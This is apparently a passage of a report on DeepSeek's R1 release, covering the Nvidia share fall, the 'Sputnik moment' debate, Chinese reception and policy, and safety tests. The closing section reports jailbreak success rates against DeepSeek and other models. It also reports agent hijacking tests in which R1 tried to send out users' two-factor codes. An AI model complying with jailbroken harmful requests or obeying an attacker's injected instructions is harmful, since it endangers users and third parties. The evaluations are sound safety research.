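| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Nvidia's share price depended on the expectation that technology companies would keep buying its chips in enormous numbers. The shares had risen 239% in 2023 and another 171% in 2024, which left room for a large fall. If a laboratory could train and run a near-frontier model for a small fraction of what analysts had assumed, their forecasts of chip demand were too high. The losses fit this reasoning. Companies that sell chips or equip data centres fell the most, while Amazon and Meta, which buy chips in bulk, ended slightly up.

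In the RUSI commentary, Roberts also attributes the panic to American AI companies facing stiffer Chinese competition than the market had assumed. That may have contributed, but it does not explain why Meta rose. A later episode also suggests that price mattered more than the developer's nationality. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was close to the frontier but not especially cheap. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5%, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and the heaviest losses in Taboga's comparison were at two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). Taboga warns against treating either set of figures as the effect of a model release. Companies were reporting earnings both times, and in 2026 fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

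### The argument that cheaper AI needs more chips

Some people thought investors had the economics backwards. Fortune (2025) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on LinkedIn. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam became worthwhile for more uses.

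If the computing needed for each AI task falls by nine-tenths, total demand for computing shrinks unless people run at least ten times as many tasks. In January 2025, people could only guess whether use would grow that much. Fortune's technology newsletter of 28 January reported that high running costs had kept many large organisations from using AI widely, which was a reason to expect growth. It added that Nvidia might still lose part of the market, because its advantage was greatest in training models and rivals were stronger in chips for running them. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor told clients to buy Nvidia shares and predicted that the industry would want "more compute, not less", according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap, biggest one-day loss*.

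Many small investors evidently agreed. They bought Nvidia at a record rate during the fall, NBC Los Angeles reported, and on Tuesday the shares rose 8.8%. After Monday's 17% fall, that still left them about 9% below Friday's close. By the end of the week prices had only partly recovered.

Demand for chips grew rapidly over the following year. In the three months to April 2026 Nvidia took in $82 billion, compared with $44 billion a year earlier. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The increase shows that the fear of falling demand was wrong. It is weaker evidence that cheap models caused the growth, because companies were also moving to reasoning models and AI agents, which use far more tokens for each task.

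### From Andreessen's post to the Senate floor

On Sunday 26 January, the day before the fall, Marc Andreessen posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". People had been using the phrase about AI for years, but this post applied it to DeepSeek. Fortune reported the post by nine on Monday morning, before the American markets opened, in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025). By Thursday, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, had used the phrase as the title of a brief, *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (FDD, 2025).

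Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, took up the phrase on Monday. In remarks printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he spoke of "today's announcement from China", although DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and announced nothing comparable that day. His fuller speech on Tuesday, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, opens with the 1957 Sputnik launch and America's win in the space race. Schumer told senators that the greater danger was China reaching AGI first. He wanted both parties to pass AI laws and "make the investments necessary for the U.S. to win".

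Trump was less alarmed when he spoke to House Republicans in Miami on Monday evening, after the markets had closed. He discussed DeepSeek for a few minutes in a long speech about immigration, taxes and tariffs. The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), records him calling the release "a wake-up call for our industries". He also called it "a positive", since American companies could copy the cheaper method and spend less, though he said nobody really knew whether the claims were true. He offered the companies deregulation, pointing to his repeal of Biden's order the week before, and elsewhere in the speech promised tariffs on foreign chips. He dismissed Biden's subsidies for chip factories as ridiculous.

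Other politicians saw DeepSeek as support for different policies. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) collected several reactions. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked how to keep America's most advanced models out of Chinese hands, with changes to the export controls in mind. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted incentives to build in the United States. Ted Cruz blamed the Biden administration for impeding American leadership. John Cornyn of Texas was not sure that DeepSeek was telling the truth, but thought that if it was, an open model was good news because American companies could build on it. National Review's *America’s Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’?* suggested that the real explanation for DeepSeek's success was smuggled chips and weak enforcement.

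Andreessen's firm published its requests on 31 January. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) asked for light regulation and support for open-source AI, and praised Trump for revoking Biden's AI orders. Rampell also says that Biden's 2023 order sought to bar open-source models as a security threat, which is wrong because the order did not forbid anyone to publish a model.

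Most of these people had wanted the same things before R1. The firm had campaigned against AI regulation in 2024, and Trump's repeal fulfilled a promise from that July. DeepSeek gave them a new argument, and the fall in Nvidia's shares made it sound urgent, though investors were mainly worried about chip sales.

### How good is the comparison with 1957?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. The satellite only transmitted a radio signal, but the rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. A month later a second Soviet satellite took a dog into orbit, and in December the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad. In 1958 the United States created NASA and the Pentagon agency now called DARPA, and Congress approved large-scale funding for science and language education.

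Historians disagree about how frightened ordinary Americans were. The traditional account describes something close to hysteria. Later work, including Yanek Mieczkowski's book on President Eisenhower and Sputnik, finds a calmer public and attributes more of the alarm to newspapers, Democratic politicians and others with an interest in calling it a crisis. Eisenhower thought the alarm was overdone, but Democrats campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, which turned out not to exist.

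Those who thought the Sputnik comparison apt, or too modest, emphasised how broad China's strengths were. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, wrote that few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company in a rival economy. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* added that free Chinese models could become the base for developers in other countries, as Android is for phones. Rampell thought the analogy probably understated the event, because software can be copied to every phone at once and AI will affect almost every kind of work.

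One argument against the Sputnik comparison is that the Soviets reached space first, while R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Atalan's CSIS commentary adds that Sputnik owed little to American expertise, while DeepSeek used American chips and published research and shared its own results openly. Roberts notes that DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest difficulty. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* (2025), fellow Michael Horowitz also judged that American companies were still ahead, but thought R1 showed that being first might not be worth much. His colleague Rush Doshi said it was too early to weaken the export controls because no one yet knew how DeepSeek had obtained its chips.

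Roberts also describes what a real Sputnik moment might look like. China could adopt cheap AI throughout its economy so much faster than the United States that Americans would slowly realise they had backed the wrong strategy. Or Chinese researchers could succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies were spending everything on larger language models.

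The Sputnik analogy is wrong about who was ahead in January 2025. It better describes the politics, because in 1957 too, people used a foreign success to promote plans they already had. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, wrote that the comparison reflected "American neuroses" more than it did DeepSeek. But the plans differed. The US responded to Sputnik largely with public money and new government bodies. Of the politicians who compared DeepSeek to Sputnik that week, Schumer came closest to asking for that, while Andreessen's firm mostly wanted the government to do less.

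### Who talked about safety

Some people did warn about safety that week. On 27 January Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote on X that the race to AGI was a very risky gamble. Two days later about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Bengio told The Guardian that DeepSeek's progress could make AI more dangerous, because a company that no longer feels far ahead will hurry and may pay less attention to safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had described a similar danger in their 2016 model of an AI race.

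These warnings reached the newspapers but do not seem to have affected what American politicians said about DeepSeek. None of the remarks quoted above from Trump, Schumer and the other senators mentions catastrophic risk, and neither do the fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations. Short quotations about a day's news are limited evidence of what people thought, but the change in Schumer's remarks is noticeable. The only disaster he described in his two speeches on DeepSeek was China winning, whereas in late 2023 he held a Senate forum on how to "guard against AI doomsday scenarios", which he announced in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*.

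Rampell's essay comes closer to absorbing the argument about risk into the case for racing China. Rampell writes that AI models are "black boxes" whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or predict, which people worried about catastrophic risk often give as a reason to slow down. Rampell instead concludes that it would be dangerous for an adversary to control such models, which it could use to distort the truth on a huge scale, and that America should therefore regulate its own developers lightly.

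## How China received DeepSeek

Nvidia's shares fell sharply two days before the Lunar New Year. "This is the best new year gift", wrote one user of Weibo, a Chinese social network, according to UTS's *How China's 'AI heroes' overcame US curbs to stun Silicon Valley*. People had begun celebrating R1 before the markets moved, according to Gulf News' *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs*, but they soon took pleasure in the alarm abroad too. Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025) quotes a magazine employee in Beijing who felt proud when she saw that DeepSeek's popularity overseas was a trending topic.

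The pride followed two difficult years. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that after the American chip controls and ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, Chinese commentators asked why China was not producing breakthroughs like ChatGPT five years after its national AI plan. Some observers doubted that it could. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

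### National destiny

Feng Ji, the producer of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might change China's *guoyun*, or "national destiny", a term from an old belief that tied the fate of the state to the stars and the rise and fall of dynasties. In *DeepSeek and Destiny*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Afra traces the term's spread from Feng's post to news headlines. Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the security company Qihoo 360, included DeepSeek in an "AI Avengers Team" against American dominance. Afra connects the enthusiasm to other successes over the Lunar New Year holiday, including a record-breaking animated film, and to a wish for reassurance after the pandemic lockdowns.

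Much of the talk about DeepSeek in China was playful. People asked the chatbot to tell their fortunes, and *Divination by Prompt* (2026) collects posts from users who asked about driving tests, absent boyfriends and lost earphones.

On New Year's Eve a fake reply to all this, modest in tone and attributed to Liang Wenfeng, circulated widely. It said that the nation's real destiny lay with "stubborn fools" who used code as bricks and algorithms as steel to build bridges to the future. *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) quotes a 19 February commentary from People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. The commentary's writer seems to have borrowed from the fake reply, since the commentary praises Hangzhou's young entrepreneurs in almost the same words about bricks, steel and bridges.

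### The story of the broken blockade

Chinese commentators quickly concluded that the American chip controls had failed. On 29 January the military commentator Chen Xi wrote that US containment of Chinese technology had "completely failed", Reuters reported. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, drew a similar conclusion, according to Defense One (2025). Another commentator called R1's release a "Pearl Harbor attack", according to *DeepSeek’s success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* (Sun and Zhang, 2025). People had drawn the same conclusion about sanctions in 2023, when Huawei released an advanced phone despite them.

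The state helped spread the celebration. Graphika's *DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* describes state, state-linked and pro-China actors promoting the idea that R1 threatened American dominance of AI. In his CSIS commentary, Atalan noted that three other Chinese laboratories had announced strong models just before the holiday, and suggested that the government had probably coordinated the announcements. The timing alone is weak evidence of this, because companies have their own reasons to publish before a long break.

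Official commentary was more restrained than the mood online. Lupano studied 27 commentaries mentioning DeepSeek, about 65,000 characters, that People's Daily Online published over two months. Lupano used software to find terms that were unusually frequent compared with ordinary Chinese web text, then read the passages around them. The leading terms included "Chinese-style modernisation" and "non-state economy". Only one article focused on DeepSeek's technology. The others usually grouped the company with five other Hangzhou firms, together called the "six little dragons", and credited their success to the Chinese people and the Party.

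The newspaper's Italian edition boasted more, for example about shaking the "invincibility" of the American technology industry. Lupano suggests that official media may be more assertive abroad to strengthen China's standing. But the Italian sample had only 15 articles and included news reports, while the Chinese one contained only commentaries, so the type of article may explain some of the difference.

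### Liang meets Xi, and officials adopt the models

On 17 February Liang joined some of China's best-known business leaders, including Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, at a meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing. Ma had disappeared from public view after regulators stopped a share sale by Alibaba's financial affiliate in November 2020, early in a long crackdown on technology companies. Lupano interprets the meeting as a bargain in which private companies would get more public support in return for working for the Party's goals. Commentaries on People's Daily Online described the companies' obligations, telling entrepreneurs to share their wealth and to value "spiritual wealth" above money. Liang did not appear in public again for at least nine months, according to Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*.

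Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. Since anyone could download them, a province could build services on them without paying to train its own. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, mentions doctors using the models to help plan treatment, hotel groups using them for customer service and officials using them to look for missing people. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, part of a Fudan University roundtable on breakthroughs and risks, the philosopher Wang (2025) described the effect as a mass education in AI on an unprecedented scale.

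The number of projects is a poor measure of how useful they were. Singer and Sheehan think provincial officials wanted to attract investment and show their competence, much as they had after the national AI plan of 2017. Many of their governments were heavily in debt. Private investors were warier, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

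### One chip, four interpretations

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) summarise their study of how officials and internet users in the US and China talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They compared US government documents, articles from the website of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at three themes that each tie something physical to a political story. Sovereignty concerns chips, scale concerns data centres, and openness concerns the files containing a model's trained parameters. They identified the dominant interpretation of the Nvidia chips behind R1 in each of the four sources.

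| | Official texts | Online public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | Continued dependence on Nvidia's software |

American officials took DeepSeek's success as a sign that chips were getting past export controls. The House select committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. In an article of 26 March, Xinhua accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry, and said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. Reddit users mostly discussed what cheap models would do to Nvidia's shares. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered DeepSeek also pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running code on its chips.

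Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps to create the evidence for it. Officials use the claim that the country is in a race to justify restrictions, spending and new institutions, and people then cite the visible results as proof of the race. The H800, for example, existed because of the chip controls, and American officials took DeepSeek's success with it as grounds for more controls. Similarly, R1's apparent efficiency did not lead either government to give up its belief in large data centres. American officials argued that efficient Chinese rivals made it more urgent to build power supplies and data centres.

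R1 changed few minds about export controls because people on each side could fit either outcome to the view they already held. Supporters of the controls could say that the controls needed tightening when DeepSeek succeeded, and could have said that the controls were working if it had failed. Chinese writers could treat either outcome as a reason for self-reliance.

Liu and Widder also say that technology enthusiasts in both countries know that the race is not simply a fact. Their comparison of views about chips supports this less strongly. A Reddit user who talks about Nvidia's share price may just own shares, and an engineer who points out China's dependence on CUDA may be saying who is ahead in a race. Giving each body of text a single label also hides disagreements within it.

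### Doubts inside China

The engineers' worry about CUDA was serious because the government wanted AI that was "independent and controllable". A model trained on American chips with American software met that aim only partly. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* traces the aim from chips up to software and language models.

The political scientist Zheng Yongnian called DeepSeek a success but said that it produced knowledge in the same way as ChatGPT. According to Sinification's *Sinicising AI*, he feared that Chinese AI would slide into Western values unless China's social sciences gave it a foundation of its own. The editors of the Beijing Cultural Review were more enthusiastic. Their essay, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, contrasted DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach with America's runaway technology capital.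 Woon, a geographer at the National University of Singapore, surveyed how Chinese scholars debate AI and geopolitics. They write about security, governance and diplomacy, and in Woon's view they present China as an active and responsible AI power. Woon thinks these writings help to set the limits of official thinking, because academic and foreign-policy circles in China overlap.

Some officials tried to calm people down. The media office of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, said in an essay on 29 January that China could match or beat whatever others did. It also criticised people who were too gloomy about Chinese technology and warned against "the narrow prism of triumphalism". Others questioned how widespread the excitement was. A reader living in China commented under Afra's essay that there was little sign of new optimism outside technology circles. The journalist Viola Zhou told Columbia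 Journalism Review that, according to a Chinese source, technologies such as OpenAI's had inspired young people, who were not trying to unseat America.

Censorship makes it hard to know how common such doubts were. It had also worried people in the industry. ChinaFile mentions a Chinese developer who suspected the authorities might suspend Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, soon after its public release because it was hard to moderate thoroughly enough.

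Even so, Chinese internet users argue about AI. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) used software to identify the topics and emotions in 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with rules. Ordinary users wrote with satire, outrage and anxiety about misinformation, plagiarism and creative work. A campaign about cheating with AI drew 2.3 billion views and, according to Zhang, contributed to national academic integrity reforms in 2024.

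Zhang reports that posts raising existential or justice-related concerns got up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy. The study puts existential worries and worries about fairness in one category, so this figure doesn't show how much interest existential risk drew on its own. Posts from prominent verified individuals averaged 117.95 likes and those from verified organisations 16.09, which is also a ratio of 7.3, so the difference in engagement may have more to do with who was posting than with the subject. The study period ended in the month of R1's release, so most of the posts show what people thought before it.

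### Control, growth and safety

Singer and Sheehan explain Chinese AI policy as a series of swings in which leaders relax the rules and use technology to promote growth when they think China is behind, then reassert control when they feel strong.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
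| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology firms, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules for chatbots, delay to a national AI law |
| From early 2025 | At the frontier after R1 | Still weak | Rapid adoption, with signs of tighter control |

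DeepSeek's success gave leaders a reason to tighten control, but the weak economy was a reason to hold off. Singer and Sheehan say this is the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth have favored opposite policies. Their own account raises some doubt about this, since the economy was growing quickly in the first period while leaders thought China was behind. There has also been only one full crackdown, which is little basis for predicting another.

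Officials tightened their control over DeepSeek. Zhejiang's authorities reportedly screened its potential investors and told recruiters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. The government told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content.

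Safety work also grew. Sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those developers had made in Seoul in May 2024. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, launched alongside an international summit in Paris. Xi warned the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and policymakers discussed systems for monitoring, warnings and emergency response.

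This work began before R1. The Party called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024, and China Media Project dates the companies' pledge, which DeepSeek signed, to December. Official interest in safety did not fade in China after R1, when American politicians were talking mainly about winning. Singer and Sheehan think concern about frontier models was spreading through Chinese policy circles. China Media Project is more sceptical that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. Before 2023, "AI safety" in China mostly meant controlling content, and the term remains ambiguous in policy documents. The pledges are therefore better evidence that the subject had official approval than that companies were doing much about loss of human control. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that companies with their own safety policies might become less willing to depart from the Party's preferences.

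### Is the Chinese government racing to AGI?

Chinese officials do not generally describe their aim that way. Their main AI policy slogan in 2025, announced in 2024 before R1, was "AI+", meaning the use of AI throughout the economy. Singer and Sheehan compare it to a meme because it conveys the leadership's goals to officials without a detailed plan. Liaoning province, for example, responded with a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. A People's Daily Online commentary from 26 February 2025, quoted by Lupano, denied that China was competing for "global scientific and technological dominance". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes developers pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of shortages and partly because of government priorities. Transformer suggests that American talk of a race may misrepresent China's aims.

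The public denials are not proof, and the official language is also competitive. The same commentary said China was becoming a "strong country" in science and technology. According to Liu and Widder, Xinhua celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead, with the United States following.

The government's response to R1 is better evidence. Officials and state companies concentrated on using DeepSeek's models, and they are not publicly known to have done anything like the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman had reportedly described. The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff show that the government considered frontier models strategically important, and it could be funding AGI work in secret. On the public evidence, though, it wanted self-reliance and widespread use, and left the pursuit of AGI largely to companies such as DeepSeek.

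Some of the people building the models do feel that they are in a race. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote in a widely shared post that AI would soon match his own specialist programming. He argued that other companies would build the same systems even if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He feared that a few companies would control the best AI, and especially did not want Anthropic to be one of them. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates the post, in which Liu breaks off a passage about communism for fear of the censors.

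### The "DeepSeek moment" in 2026

Chinese state media had been uneasy with the Sputnik comparison from the start. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, the China Daily columnist Zhou (2025) asked DeepSeek's model about the comparison in February 2025 and approvingly quoted its advice to "stay calm" about excessive praise. Zhou also wrote that attempts to contain China would be futile because its rise was unstoppable. In November, *Innovation or 'theft'?* (2025), from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, accused some Western media of exaggerating risks to make China's AI progress seem threatening.

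On 13 July 2026, People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) presented the "DeepSeek moment" as the opposite of a Sputnik moment. The article says Sputnik belonged to an age of military rivalry in which each side kept its technology to itself, while R1 expressed a Chinese tradition, thousands of years old, of harmony and shared benefit. It says China develops advanced technology for all humanity and not "to outcompete rival powers", and supports this with statements Xi made in 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed. Its opening list of recent Chinese breakthroughs includes hypersonic systems, which are best known for their use in missiles.

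## Safety tests of DeepSeek's models

American security researchers began testing R1 the same week Chinese commentators were celebrating it. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. R1 was easier to jailbreak than nearly all the models testers compared it with, and DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4, had much the same weakness. American officials and journalists often presented such results as a danger from China, although an American open-weight model did almost as badly in the best-known test.

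### The first tests

Cisco, the American network equipment company, published that test on 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares fell. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then tried to jailbreak each model on each request, for under $50 in total.

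| Model | Developer | Weights | Requests on which a jailbreak succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

R1 was clearly weaker than o1-preview, an early version of the model it was competing with. Llama resisted two of the 50 requests and R1 resisted none, but that difference is too small to show that R1 was weaker than Llama. If the two models were equally weak, both refusals would come from the same model about half the time by chance.

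Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safeguards. ITPro pointed out that there was no direct evidence of this. The Cisco article also advised businesses to buy safeguards from third parties, which Cisco sells.

Enkrypt AI, another company that sells safeguards, announced its results on the same day. According to Enkrypt AI (2025), R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, and 3.5 times more likely than o1 or Claude 3 Opus to produce material on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. R1 produced harmful content in 45% of the relevant tests and insecure or malicious code in 78% of the cybersecurity tests.

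Enkrypt AI's announcement does not give the number of tests. It compares R1 with Claude 3 Opus on bias, GPT-4o on toxic language and o1 on insecure code, so it does not show how R1 did overall against any one of them. Its example of a biological and chemical threat is R1's explanation of how mustard gas acts on DNA, which toxicology textbooks also explain. A third security firm, AppSOC, reported that R1 failed 91% of its jailbreak tests, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*.

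Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that people cannot easily find through Google or in textbooks. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview published on 5 February (Schneider, 2025), Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing the information.

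Amodei gave no figures and did not name the DeepSeek model. He told Schneider that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous" in this way, though they might be within a year or two. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and argued for tighter chip controls in the same interview. But he also urged DeepSeek's engineers to take the risks seriously, and said he would be happy for them to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

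### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek itself published the most detailed comparison from 2025, in a long safety report it added when revising *DeepSeek-R1* for Nature. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called the publication a significant shift towards transparency, because Chinese companies had said less about such risks than American ones.

DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. They asked the questions directly and then with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were unsafe. The company tested its models both alone and with the filter from its official service, which checks suspicious conversations and can withdraw an answer.

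| Model | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek had little reason to exaggerate R1's failures, so the 85.9% figure strongly supports what Cisco and the others had found. With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than o1 under attack, mainly because the service rejected 87.3% of the questions. Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter. DeepSeek advised developers who build services on R1 to add a similar one.

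The company also ran six public safety tests, where R1 with its filter averaged 95.0%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The filter made by far the largest difference on HarmBench, the collection Cisco had used, where it raised R1's score from 35.0% to 89.3%. DeepSeek said R1 did badly there on intellectual property, for example by supplying the lyrics to "What a Wonderful World" on request. A poor HarmBench score therefore partly reflects how a model treats copyright.

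### The US government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the American AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but under a common jailbreaking technique it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

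CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling someone's email. An attacker hijacks an agent by getting it to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to be vulnerable to this than those running on American frontier models. In one test, R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025).

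CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, and so without DeepSeek's filter. Nobody outside the companies can download GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI must have used them through online services, where developers can add filters. The evaluation realistically tests what a business gets when it downloads a DeepSeek model, but it doesn't isolate how well each company trained its models to refuse.

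CAISI wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that it was not claiming any model was generally superior, MeriTalk reported. In the official announcement, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the report was clear that "American AI dominates".

### V4 in 2026

DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request that testers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, made directly. But when the testers tried three kinds of jailbreak on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). One of the jailbreaks had been public since the time of an earlier model, V3.2, and worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

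The FAR.AI team used DeepSeek's official programming interface, so the filter that the company described in Nature either did not cover that interface or failed to stop them. The test showed that V4's safeguards were weak, but the team did not report results for other companies' models to compare them with. The US government's main evaluation of V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) measured the model's ability and cost, but not its safeguards or censorship. CAISI judged the model about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared V4 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI. It found that GLM-5.2 might be more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than V4 and the other Chinese model tested.

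### Refusals, censorship and user data

News coverage often combined jailbreaks with two other complaints about DeepSeek, that it censored political answers and put users' data at risk, though the three problems affect different people. On 29 January, The Washington Times (2025) reported in a single article that DeepSeek obeyed the Communist Party's restrictions and was easy to jailbreak. These are almost opposite faults, since the first means refusing too much and the second too little.

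| Problem | Who is at risk | Does running a downloaded copy solve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak refusal of harmful requests | Victims of crimes or attacks that the model helps with | No, and it removes DeepSeek's filter |
| Censorship and political slant | Readers who get evasive or misleading answers | No, the slant is in the model |
| Insecure user data | People who type private information into DeepSeek's app | Yes, the information stays on the user's machine |

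Censorship is the complaint most clearly connected with China. Rules from 2023 require Chinese developers to make their models uphold "core socialist values". Promptfoo, a security firm, asked DeepSeek's model 1,156 sensitive questions, and it refused to answer many of them. Ticong reported that in CAISI's September evaluation, V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

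CAISI used a larger set of questions that winter. When the questions were in Chinese, R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, each agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points. Kimi agreed with 7% when the questions were in English.

Other kinds of political bias do not depend on which country a model comes from. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested how aggressively models recommended responding to more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek's model was more hawkish than GPT-4o, but so were Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta.

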